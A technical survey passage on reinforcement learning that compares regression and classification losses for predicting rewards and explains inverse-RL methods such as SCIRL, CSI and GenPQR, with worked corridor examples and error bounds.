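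*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that trains on experience generated by its own learned model. DreamerV3 avoids the bias by leaving the rewards uncompressed and spacing the bins unevenly. Suppose the bins for nonnegative rewards are at e^k − 1 for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which puts the lowest ones at 0, 1.72, 6.39 and 19.09. A reward of 10 then has a weight of 0.716 on the bin at 6.39 and 0.284 on the bin at 19.09. For the gamble, the network learns probabilities of 0.9 for the bin at 0, 0.0716 for 6.39 and 0.0284 for 19.09, which give the correct average of 1. The 0.0284 doesn't mean that the transition ever gives a reward of 19.09, because two-hot encoding preserves the mean of the rewards but not their exact distribution.

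Hafner and colleagues also propose a simpler method, training with squared error on logarithmically compressed rewards, but they recommend bins when the targets may be random. On the gamble, the simpler method would predict 0.27.

Bins also limit the size of training updates. If a regression model predicts 0 for a reward of 300, the slope of its squared error with respect to the prediction is −600. With cross-entropy, the slope for each bin's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target weight, which is between −1 and 1 whatever the reward. *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023) uses DreamerV3's reward predictor and cites this limit as its benefit.

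When bins are widely spaced, a small error in probability can cause a large error in the predicted reward. DreamerV3's outermost bins are at about plus and minus 485 million, so a mistaken probability of one in a million on the top bin adds 485 to the prediction. Hafner and colleagues noticed that untrained networks could predict large rewards, which delayed learning. They solved this by initializing the output layer's weights to zero. Every bin then starts with the same probability, so the positive and negative bins cancel out and the initial prediction is zero.

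### Histogram losses and what carries over from value functions

In two-hot encoding, the label for 3.7 has no weight on bin 5 or on bin 50, so the loss ignores the fact that 5 is much closer. Histogram losses use this ordering by spreading the label over more bins. In the version that Farebrother and colleagues recommend, HL-Gauss, the modeller centres a normal distribution on the target and gives each bin the share of the distribution that falls inside it. They usually set the standard deviation to 0.75 of a bin's width. For a target of 3.7 and bins of width 1, the labels are:

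| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.462 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The HL-Gauss weights also average to 3.7, up to rounding.

Farebrother and colleagues used these losses to train Q-functions and other value functions, which estimate long-run totals, rather than to predict single rewards. Across 60 Atari games, agents trained with HL-Gauss did substantially better than agents trained with squared error. Two-hot encoding did worse than squared error, so using cross-entropy does not guarantee an improvement. Giving the network a classifier's output layer but training it with squared error brought no gain. In a test on 13 games with between 21 and 201 bins, HL-Gauss beat two-hot encoding over a wide range of standard deviations, and the best standard deviation did not depend on the number of bins.

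Only some of the reasons for this success apply to rewards. A Q-function's training targets include the network's own estimates of later rewards, so they change during training. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the success partly to cross-entropy handling changing targets better, but an observed reward stays fixed once it is in the dataset. Their other explanation, that cross-entropy tolerates noise better, is more relevant. When they added random noise to the recorded rewards in an Atari dataset, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. When they instead removed a source of randomness from the games, the two losses performed about equally.

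Their chess experiment is the closest to reward prediction, because its targets were fixed. Networks learned to reproduce the move evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, from 15 billion examples. Networks trained with HL-Gauss were better at solving chess puzzles than those trained with labels that put each evaluation in a single bin. Earlier researchers had found that single-bin labels beat squared error on this task. A chess evaluation depends on how the rest of the game is expected to go, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about predicting immediate rewards.

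Cross-entropy does not require bins. In *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success*, Abraham converts a reward r between −R and R into a success probability of 1/2 + r/(2R). With R = 10, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of 0 becomes 0.5. The gamble's average success probability is 0.55, which converts back to a reward of exactly 1, because the conversion is a straight line and so preserves averages. Abraham applied the method to value functions in three sets of benchmarks. It performed as well as squared error or slightly better, but tended to do worse than a binned method that models the whole distribution of returns, most clearly in the largest experiment. The advantage of binned methods may therefore come partly from modelling a distribution.

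### Direct comparisons on reward prediction

The clearest test of the two losses on rewards themselves comes from Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, MR.Q, learns features by predicting rewards, next states and the ends of episodes, and then trains a Q-function and a policy on those features. It normally predicts rewards with a classification loss. The researchers replaced this with squared error and measured the change in normalised score over five runs:

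| Benchmark | Change after switching to squared error |
|---|---|
| Gym (simulated locomotion) | +0.10 (interval −0.02 to 0.19) |
| DeepMind Control, body-sensor inputs | −0.06 |
| DeepMind Control, image inputs | −0.05 |
| Atari | −0.79 (interval −0.86 to −0.73) |

Squared error was clearly worse on Atari and made little difference elsewhere, probably because rewards in locomotion tasks tend to vary smoothly with the robot's movement, while Atari games award points in sudden jumps whose size differs from game to game. But MR.Q, like UNREAL, never uses its predicted rewards as rewards, so the experiment measures which loss produces better features. An agent that maximised the predictions might give different results.

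Hafner and colleagues tested the two-hot loss in DreamerV3, an agent that does learn from predicted rewards. Removing the loss lowered average performance on 14 varied tasks, though by less than removing either of two other components. The test changed the reward and value predictors together, so the effect of the reward loss alone is unknown.

Regression is still reasonable when rewards involve little chance. In *FaST*, Campa, Das and Das (2026) generate artificial transitions to supplement recorded datasets of simulated locomotion and mazes. They train the reward model with squared error because the state, action and next state almost completely determine the reward. Agents trained on these transitions did about as well as agents trained on transitions from an established generator that is over 90 times slower. Even for mazes with rewards of 0 or 1, they use regression and apply a threshold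 to the output, though they acknowledge that a classifier would be more principled. The threshold is harmless if each maze transition always earns the same reward, but it would turn the 0.1 chance of a reward into 0.

Campa and colleagues do use a classifier to predict whether an episode ends, which happens in fewer than 1% of transitions in some of their datasets. They set the classifier's threshold so that the predicted rate of endings matches the rate in the data, though individual predictions may still be wrong.

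### Rewards that the model misses

Neither loss ensures that a model learns to predict rare rewards. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward model missed many sparse rewards. In one environment, a simulated desk with a robot arm, the agent receives a bonus of 300 for each of several tasks it completes in order. The reward model did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first.

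They suggest that squared error causes this. If a model predicts a reward of 1 one step late, it is wrong at two steps and its total squared error is 2, whereas predicting 0 throughout gives an error of only 1. This explanation is incomplete, because the model can get a lower error by splitting an uncertain reward between the possible steps. If the reward is equally likely to come at either of two steps, predicting 0.5 at both gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

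The failures occurred even though DreamerV3 uses two-hot encoding and cross-entropy rather than squared error. On the desk tasks, Lee, Abbeel and Lee tried squared error and absolute error instead, but neither solved the problem. Absolute error made the agent much worse, as one would expect from a loss that is minimized by predicting 0 for any reward that occurs less than half the time.

They tested two other explanations on the same tasks. Oversampling sequences with sparse rewards improved the agent, so a shortage of examples was part of the problem. Enlarging the reward model made almost no difference. The remaining explanation is that the exact moment of reward can be hard to identify. For example, when the reward comes as a block first touches a bin, the camera images just before and after contact look nearly the same.

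Their remedy is to keep the loss but replace each reward label with a weighted average of the rewards at nearby steps, using weights that add up to 1. Averaging over nine steps, for example, turns a bonus of 300 into nine rewards of about 33. A prediction that is a step early or late is then only slightly wrong. Smoothing helped agents learn faster and perform better on the desk tasks, on rotating a block with a robot hand, and on loading rocks into a truck. It also worked better than oversampling. Each comparison used three training runs.

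Better detection did not always lead to a better agent. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, smoothing improved the detection of rewards for 15 of 19 achievements, yet agents trained with symmetric smoothing scored lower than those trained without it. A detection counts as successful when the prediction exceeds half the labelled reward at the right step, so the measure does not penalise predicting rewards where there are none. Symmetric smoothing produced more of these false rewards, probably because the model must predict a reward several steps ahead. Averaging only over past rewards produced fewer, and Lee, Abbeel and Lee prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the state includes enough history.

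An older method spreads the reward much further back in time. Hlynsson and Wiskott label each step with the final reward multiplied by gamma once for each remaining step, over as many as 64 steps, and train with squared error. With gamma at 0.9, the expert's three steps in the corridor get the labels 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the Q-values of going right. The model predicts how close the goal is, but its output makes a poor reward on its own because an agent in cell 3 would earn more by walking back and forth (about 8.5) than by finishing (1), as with the corridor model trained only on the expert's steps. Hlynsson and Wiskott avoid this by keeping the environment's reward and adding gamma times the prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current state. This change to the reward, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy the same.

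## Learning a reward by classifying the expert's actions

An action classifier can learn from demonstrations alone, without the observed rewards that a reward-prediction model needs. In 2012, Klein and colleagues showed how to build such a classifier so that training it also produces a reward function. A year later, the same group showed how to extract a reward from a classifier built for any purpose.

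### Scores and Q-values

Many action classifiers score each action in a state and pick the highest-scoring one, just as a greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes the classifier's rule as "curiously reminiscent" of this policy. If the expert acts optimally, its action has the highest Q-value under the true reward, so the action that an accurate classifier scores highest is also the one with the highest Q-value.

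The classifier's scores and the Q-values may agree only on which action is best. In cell 1 of the corridor, going right has a Q-value of 0.81 and going left 0.729, but scores of 1 and 0 classify the expert's action just as well. Ordinary classification also doesn't require the scores in cell 1 to be related to those in cell 2, whereas the Bellman equation relates the Q-values of neighbouring cells through the reward. A method therefore has to use the Bellman equation to get a reward from the scores. Structured Classification for IRL (SCIRL), the 2012 method, uses it before training to set the form of the score, while Cascaded Supervised IRL (CSI), the 2013 method, uses it after training.

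### Building the score from feature expectations

SCIRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state:

R(s) = w1 × f1(s) + w2 × f2(s) + …

The modeller chooses the features, such as a car's lane and speed, and the method has to find the weights. A Q-value is an expected discounted sum of rewards, so the weights factor out of it:

Q(s, a) = w1 × m1(s, a) + w2 × m2(s, a) + …

Here m1(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of feature 1 when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert's policy. The list of these sums, one for each feature, is the feature expectation of the state and action, also called a successor feature (*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, 2019). Each entry is the Q-function of the expert's policy for a hypothetical reward equal to that feature, so any method for estimating the Q-function of a fixed policy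 can estimate it.

Klein and colleagues use the feature expectations as inputs to a linear action classifier, so an action's score is the weighted sum above. They train the weights to give the expert's actions the highest scores. The same weights, applied to the features themselves, define the reward.

Any classifier with a linear score will do. Klein and colleagues use a large-margin classifier, which minimises

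average of [highest value of (score of a + L(a)) over all actions a − score of the expert's action] + (lambda / 2) × (w1² + w2² + …)

L(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other, so an example adds no loss only if the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than every alternative. The last term discourages large weights, and lambda sets how strongly. After training, the modeller can discard the feature expectations, because computing the reward of a new state requires only that state's features.

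Most earlier IRL methods propose a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy with the expert's, adjust the reward and repeat. SCIRL only evaluates the expert's policy, which is much easier than finding the best policy for a reward.

### SCIRL in the corridor

Suppose there is one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The weights w1 to w4 are then the rewards for being in each cell. Because the agent collects a cell's reward while it is there, the goal's reward arrives one step later than in the original corridor, where it came with the step into cell 4. This delay multiplies every Q-value for the goal's reward by 0.9 but doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

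An agent in cell 3 that goes right is in cell 3 now and in cell 4 after one step, so the score is w3 + 0.9 × w4. If it goes left and then follows the expert, it passes through cells 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the score is w3 + 0.9 × w2 + 0.81 × w3 + 0.729 × w4. Going right has the higher score if

0.171 × w4 > 0.9 × w2 + 0.81 × w3

The other two cells give similar conditions. The last two columns of the table show how much the score for right exceeds the score for left under two rewards.

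| Cell | Condition for preferring right | Reward of 1 in cell 4 | Cost of 1 in cells 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 w2 + 0.081 w3 + 0.0729 w4 > 0.9 w1 | 0.0729 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.171 w3 + 0.1539 w4 > 0.9 w1 + 0.81 w2 | 0.1539 | 1.539 |
| 3 | 0.171 w4 > 0.9 w2 + 0.81 w3 | 0.171 | 1.71 |

Both rewards satisfy all three conditions, so we cannot tell from the demonstration whether the expert wants to reach the goal or dislikes spending time elsewhere. The margins in the last column are exactly ten times as large because, with gamma at 0.9, a reward of −1 per step until the goal adds up to −10 plus ten times the discounted reward for reaching it.

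The training loss does distinguish the two rewards. For the expert's action to score at least 1 higher than every alternative in every cell, the goal reward has to be 13.7, while a cost of 1.37 per cell is enough. The squared weights add up to 188 with the goal reward and 5.6 with the cost, so the penalty on large weights makes the loss lower for the cost. This difference comes from the classifier and is not evidence about the expert.

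### The error bound

Klein and colleagues prove that if the classifier is accurate and the feature expectations are well estimated, the expert is close to optimal under the learned reward. Their bound is

average shortfall ≤ C / (1 − gamma) × (e_Q + e_c × 2 × gamma × R_max / (1 − gamma))

The shortfall is the extra discounted reward that the best policy would collect compared with the expert, counted in the learned reward and averaged over the states that the expert visits. The other terms are:

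- e_c, the share of those states in which the classifier picks a different action from the expert.
- e_Q, the damage from badly estimated feature expectations. In each state, every action's score differs from its correct Q-value under the learned reward by some error. e_Q is the gap between the largest and smallest of these errors, averaged over the expert's states.
- R_max, the largest absolute value of the learned reward.
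- C, the concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often other policies could visit a state than the expert does. It takes the worst case at each time step, gives later steps less weight, and is at least 1.

The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most C / (1 − gamma) times the average gain from departing from the expert for a single action. It then splits this gain into two parts. The first is how much better the best action is than the classifier's choice, which is above zero only because of errors in the scores and gives the e_Q term. The second is how much better the classifier's choice is than the expert's, which is at most 2 × gamma × R_max / (1 − gamma) where the two differ and zero elsewhere.

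The guarantee weakens quickly as gamma approaches 1. With perfect feature expectations, rewards between −1 and 1, C = 1 and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, the bound is 1.8 for gamma = 0.9, where the values of two policies can differ by at most 20. For gamma = 0.99, the bound is 198 and the largest possible difference is 200, so the bound is almost uninformative. If some policy can reach a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

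Even a shortfall of zero means only that the expert is optimal under the learned reward. It doesn't limit how badly an agent trained on that reward might do under the true one. Suppose SCIRL gave cell 4 a reward of 1 and cell 3 a reward of 0.2. All three conditions hold, so the expert is optimal. Starting from cell 3, finishing is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.10, while stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever is worth 1.05. An agent that followed the second policy would lose less than 5% of the learned reward but would get none of the true reward.

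A reward of zero everywhere is an old problem for IRL because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. It also satisfies the bound. SCIRL avoids it because the weights come from training a classifier, and a classifier with zero weights is very poor. All actions get the same score, so it picks at random and is wrong half the time with two actions and 80% of the time with five. Klein and colleagues consider a zero reward very unlikely, though their proof doesn't rule it out. If the chosen features cannot separate the expert's actions from the alternatives, the classifier may do little better than guessing.

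### Actions that the expert never tried

Training needs a feature expectation for every action in each demonstrated state, including the actions the expert did not take. With a simulator, the modeller can estimate these by trying each action and then following the expert's policy. Recorded transitions also work if they include some non-expert actions. Demonstrations alone don't show where the other actions lead.

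For this case, Klein and colleagues propose a heuristic that sets the feature expectation of an untried action to gamma times that of the expert's action. It assumes that a wrong action wastes one step, earns nothing and has no other effect. In the doctoral thesis *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) compares this to a driving-school car in which the passenger briefly nudges the wheel and the driver corrects at once. The error bound doesn't cover the heuristic, and Klein warns that it probably fails where the smallest deviation leads to an unrecoverable failure.

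The heuristic can also fail when mistakes are easy to correct, as in the corridor. An agent that goes left from cell 3 passes through cell 2 and then cell 3 again, but the heuristic leaves out both visits. The condition for preferring right becomes 0.1 × w3 + 0.09 × w4 > 0. A reward for cell 3 alone satisfies this condition, but a reward of −1 per cell does not, even though it explains the expert's actions perfectly.

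Training makes the problem worse here. Under the heuristic, the learned weights are a combination of the feature expectations of the expert's actions. Cell 4 comes one step after cell 3 in each of these, so its weight is always 0.9 times that of cell 3. An agent trained on this reward earns more by never finishing. If the recording instead continued indefinitely with the expert in cell 4, that cell would get at least nine times the weight of cell 3, and the learned reward would lead the agent to the goal.

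### A classifier followed by a regression

SCIRL requires a linear score and an estimate of the feature expectations. CSI, which Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced, requires neither. It has three steps:

1. Train any score-based action classifier on the demonstrations, giving a score q(s, a).
2. Treat the scores as Q-values and solve the Bellman equation for the reward. For each recorded transition from s to s' by action a, the reward target is q(s, a) − gamma × (highest score in s').
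3. Fit a regression model that predicts these targets from the state and action.

The transitions in the second step should include non-expert actions. If next states are random, a single transition gives a noisy target, but regression with squared error averages out the noise. The second step defines the reward so that the classifier's scores satisfy the Bellman equation, which makes the classifier's policy optimal for that reward.

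In the corridor, suppose the classifier gives right a score of 1 and left a score of 0 in every cell. No reward can follow cell 4, so its score is 0. The targets for going right are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in cells 1 and 2, and 1 in cell 3. The target for going left is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 everywhere. This reward makes the expert optimal, but it gives a positive reward for going right in cells where the true reward is 0.

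The targets also depend on the constant added to all the scores in a cell, which training doesn't determine. Adding 5 to both scores in cell 2 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it lowers the target for going right from cell 1 from 0.1 to −4.4 and raises the one for going right from cell 2 to 5.1. The expert remains optimal because the change is a form of potential-based shaping.

With demonstrations alone, CSI has targets only for the expert's actions, so the regression model may predict higher rewards for the others. To prevent this, Klein adds artificial examples that give every untried action in a demonstrated state a target equal to the lowest expert target minus 1. In the corridor this is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which happens to be the correct value. In general, this target is a guess based on the assumption that the expert's actions have higher rewards at every step, which is false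 if the expert accepts a lower reward now to gain more later.

CSI's error bound has the same left side as SCIRL's:

average shortfall ≤ (e_c × D + e_R × (1 + C')) / (1 − gamma)

D is the largest gap between the best and worst scores in any state. e_R is the regression model's average absolute error in the states the expert visits, under the policy that makes this error largest, so it includes errors on actions the expert avoids. C' is a concentration coefficient for the best policy under the learned reward, and is never larger than SCIRL's. Klein argues that e_R is easier to control than e_Q because it is an ordinary regression error, and many regression methods are available to reduce it. But SCIRL's classifier accounts for the future through the feature expectations, while CSI's classifier treats each state separately. This bound doesn't cover the artificial examples either.

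### Driving and mountain-car experiments

The group tested both methods on two small simulated tasks, using only expert transitions and the heuristics. In the highway task, a car overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane road and can also drive on the verges. The task has five actions and 729 states. In Klein's version, the expert's reward is 1 for driving at top speed, −1 for a collision and −0.5 for leaving the road. Scores are averages over all states, most of which don't appear in the demonstrations.

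The 2012 experiment compared SCIRL with an older iterative method that had the exact model of the simulator and solved the reinforcement-learning problem 70 times. With about 100 expert transitions, SCIRL did as well as the older method, and both came close to the expert. Running SCIRL on 400 transitions took roughly a hundredth as long as running the older method.

In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and must first back up the opposite slope. The demonstrations include no states where the car is near the goal but moving away from it, although the tests can start from any state. Klein measured the number of steps to the goal and compared SCIRL and CSI with relative entropy IRL, which needs random transitions as well as the expert's. SCIRL did better with 30 expert transitions than relative entropy IRL with 300. On the highway task, all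 three methods performed similarly.

Klein also compared SCIRL and CSI directly, repeating each experiment 100 times. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good on average. Klein counts values below 0.01 as significant.

| Task | Expert transitions | p-value | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | CSI |
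| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 | no clear difference |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 | no clear difference |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 | no clear difference |
| Highway | 9 | 0.30 | no clear difference |
| Highway | 49 | 0.0089 | CSI |
| Highway | 100 | 0.0018 | CSI |
| Highway | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | CSI |
| Highway | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | CSI |

The tiny p-values on the highway mean that CSI's advantage is reliable, but Klein describes it as slight.

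In practice, the methods need more data than these results suggest. They learned the reward from expert transitions alone, but turning it into a policy required more information. For this step, Klein used 5,000 random transitions on the mountain car and the simulator's exact dynamics on the highway. Both methods also beat a plain action classifier, which had neither the random transitions nor the dynamics.

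### Penalising the implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, use the inverted Bellman equation during training instead of after it. They add a penalty to the large-margin loss:

lambda × average of |q(s, a) − gamma × (highest score in s')|

The expression between the bars is CSI's reward target, so the penalty favours scores that imply rewards close to zero on most transitions. This suits tasks whose true reward is sparse. The penalty can use any recorded transitions, including random ones. The method returns a policy that picks the highest-scoring action, and it leaves the reward implicit. Piot and colleagues build the score by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, so nobody has to choose features.

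Piot and colleagues tested the penalised classifier on the highway with gamma at 0.99, this time giving every method the same transitions for every stage. With expert transitions alone, the penalised classifier beat the unpenalised one. SCIRL did poorly because the reinforcement-learning algorithm optimising its reward failed to converge. After they added 100 random trajectories of 10 steps, SCIRL with 3,645 features and the penalised classifier with 30 trees performed about equally well. On 100 randomly generated decision problems with sparse rewards, the penalised classifier did best. Its lead over the unpenalised one was slight with expert data alone but became large when the random trajectories were added.

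### Recent versions of the cascade

Later researchers have kept CSI's order of steps but changed the methods used in them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from estimated action probabilities instead of large-margin scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar inversion for language models that treats the model's raw next-token scores as Q-values.

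*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cascade to continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, which can't be listed and classified. The method starts with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise in small steps. The policy learns how to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. If the probability that the expert chooses an action grows exponentially with its Q-value, the direction of this change also gives the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action. Chen and colleagues fit a Q-function to these slopes and add a margin that keeps the Q-values of the expert's actions above those of slightly altered copies.

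Slopes don't determine how high the Q-values are in one state compared with another, as adding 5 to the scores in cell 2 showed. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a separate offset for each state. They choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the Q-values zero once an episode has ended. Then they invert the Bellman equation and fit the reward by regression, as in CSI. Leaving out the offsets lowered performance on all the tasks they tested.

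On six simulated maze and manipulation tasks, the learned reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods. Training was also faster, because the method never alternates between updating a reward and updating a policy. For a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, training took 0.62 hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy, compared with 1.57 hours for the fastest alternative. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues cut the number of demonstrations to a half or a quarter, since the method learns about Q-values only near actions that the expert took.

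## How far demonstrations determine the reward

SCIRL and CSI each return a single reward function, although many others would make the same expert optimal. The range of possible rewards is especially wide if the expert is perfect, because the demonstrations then show only which actions are best in each state. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert makes mistakes and treats the frequency of each mistake as evidence of how much reward it loses, but many rewards still fit the demonstrations.

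### An expert who makes mistakes

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability that the expert chooses action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). An action whose Q-value is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The Q-values satisfy two equations:

Q(s, a) = average of [r(s, a, s') + gamma × V(s')] over the possible next states s'

V(s) = log(sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b)

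V(s) is the value of state s, and it is 0 once an episode has ended. It includes a bonus that the expert receives at every step for choosing unpredictably, equal to the entropy of the choice. The entropy is 0 if the expert always picks the same action and log 2, or about 0.69, if it picks between two actions with equal probability.

Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus lets the model treat poor actions as random mistakes. The method's full name is maximum causal entropy IRL, and "causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness of the expert's own choices. A bonus for the randomness of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut point out that economists use the same equations to describe an agent that always takes the best action,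 but a random shock changes each action's reward at every step.

### The log-probability as a reward

If an action classifier has learned the expert's probabilities π(a|s) exactly, then r(s, a) = log π(a|s) is a valid reward. If V is 0 in every state, the first equation gives Q(s, a) = log π(a|s), and the second gives V(s) = log(sum of π(b|s) over all actions b) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. An expert with these Q-values chooses each action with probability π(a|s).

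The same argument works for any policy, good or bad, that gives every action nonzero probability. Suppose an expert goes right with probability 0.9 in each of the corridor's first three cells. The reward in each of these cells is then log 0.9 = −0.105 for going right and log 0.1 = −2.303 for going left. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly but doesn't indicate that cell 4 is the goal, so even a perfect action classifier can fail to identify what the expert wanted.

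### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Potential-based shaping turns one valid reward into many others. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states where the episode has ended, and define

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s)

To see that the policy stays the same, try V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) as the new value. The new Q-value is then

Q'(s, a) = average of [r(s, a, s') + gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s) + gamma × (V(s') − Φ(s'))] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

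because the two terms in Φ(s') cancel. Putting Q' into the second equation gives V(s) − Φ(s) again, so the guess was right. Shaping lowers every action's Q-value in a state by the same amount. This multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities as they were.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that only one other kind of change has this property. It moves reward between the states an action can lead to while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 2.

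Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the expert acted. Enough data from a true maximum-entropy expert would therefore let us rank every policy there correctly. Data from an expert who always acts optimally would not be enough, because two rewards can have the same optimal actions and still rank the other policies differently.

### Fixing one reward to find the rest

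Suppose the expert makes a single choice and goes right with probability 0.9. With no future to consider, the Q-values are simply the rewards, so

reward for right − reward for left = log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197

The difference between the two rewards is the log-odds of going right. The expert's behaviour determines this difference but not the individual rewards. A normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action or an average reward over actions, then determines both.

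| What the modeller fixes | Reward for right | Reward for left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (log-probabilities) | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| left at 0 | 2.197 | 0 |
| the plain average at 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 |
| the average weighted by the expert's probabilities at 0 | 0.220 | −1.978 |

Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to 0. This is an assumption about the expert that the expert's choices cannot confirm.

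The inferred values also depend on how noisy the expert is. If the probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/2), the same behaviour implies a difference in Q of 4.394. Choices alone do not determine the noise level, so they determine rewards only up to a positive multiple, which does not affect the ranking of policies.

### GenPQR

When the expert makes a series of choices, the number that shaping attaches to a state affects the rewards of the steps leading into it, so a method has to solve for all the states' numbers together. Van der Laan and colleagues do this with Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), proposed in 2025 and later revised. The modeller chooses a reference policy μ and a target g(s) for each state, and requires the average reward in state s, weighted by μ, to equal g(s). If μ always chooses one "anchor" action, that action's reward is fixed at g(s).

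Every reward that explains the expert is the log-probability plus some shaping, if rewards depend only on the state and action. Averaging such a reward over μ and setting the result equal to g(s) gives

Φ(s) = average of [log π(a|s) − g(s) + gamma × Φ(s')]

with a drawn from μ. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of following μ when the reward is log π(a|s) − g(s). It has exactly one bounded solution, so the normalisation selects exactly one reward. The theorem requires gamma below 1, some probability for every action, log-probabilities that stay bounded, and data that cover the states to which the recorded steps lead.

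GenPQR has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Estimate the Q-function of μ for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). Start with Q = 0 everywhere. For each recorded transition, compute the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + gamma × (average of Q in s' under μ). Fit a regression model to the targets, then repeat with the new Q.
3. Compute the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q in s under μ) + g(s).

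The normalisation settles the constant in each state, which CSI leaves to the classifier.

Suppose the corridor expert goes right with probability 0.9, and the reward for going left is fixed at 0. The reference policy always goes left, so it never leaves the corridor and collects −2.303 at every step. Its value is −2.303 / (1 − 0.9) = −23.03 in each of the first three cells. Step 3 then gives a reward for going right of 2.197 in cells 1 and 2, and 22.92 in cell 3. The reward in cell 3 is larger because going right there ends the episode. An expert who goes left from cell 3 gets no immediate reward but still has a future worth 20.72, and finishing must be worth 2.197 more than that.

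### Where the errors come from

The error in the recovered reward has an upper bound:

error in r ≤ √A × [error in Q + (1 + gamma × √C / (1 − gamma)) × error in log π]

Each error is a root-mean-square average over the expert's data, and step 2 introduces the error in Q. A is the largest ratio of an action's probability under μ to its probability under the expert. If the expert takes the anchor action with a probability of only 0.01 in some state, A is 100 and the bound grows tenfold. C is A multiplied by two similar ratios, which compare the states that μ would visit with the states in the data. Even in the best case, where C = 1, the error in log π is multiplied by 10 at gamma = 0.9 and by 100 at gamma = 0.99.

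The error in Q has three sources: stopping after finitely many rounds of regression, using a model that cannot represent the targets, and having limited data. The first shrinks in proportion to gamma raised to the number of rounds. In their experiments with neural networks, Van der Laan and colleagues use eight rounds at gamma = 0.9, which only reduces this part of the bound to 43% of its initial size.

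The reward is also harder to learn from a nearly perfect expert, who makes few of the mistakes that show how much worse one action is than another. The bound on the error in log π grows with 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability of any action, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

### GenPQR against DeepPQR

DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues (2020), also starts from the expert's action probabilities and an anchor action with a known reward. It estimates the anchor's Q-values using only the transitions in which the expert took that action, whereas GenPQR can learn from every transition. Van der Laan and colleagues compared the two in DeepPQR's simulated environment, which has five actions and an anchor whose true reward is 0. They gave both methods the same estimate of the expert's policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered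 reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Recorded trajectories | Share of steps with the anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has a large advantage over DeepPQR only when the anchor action is rare. Adding actions makes it rarer. In 2,500 trajectories, the number of anchor steps fell from about 6,400 with five actions to about 800 with 40. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

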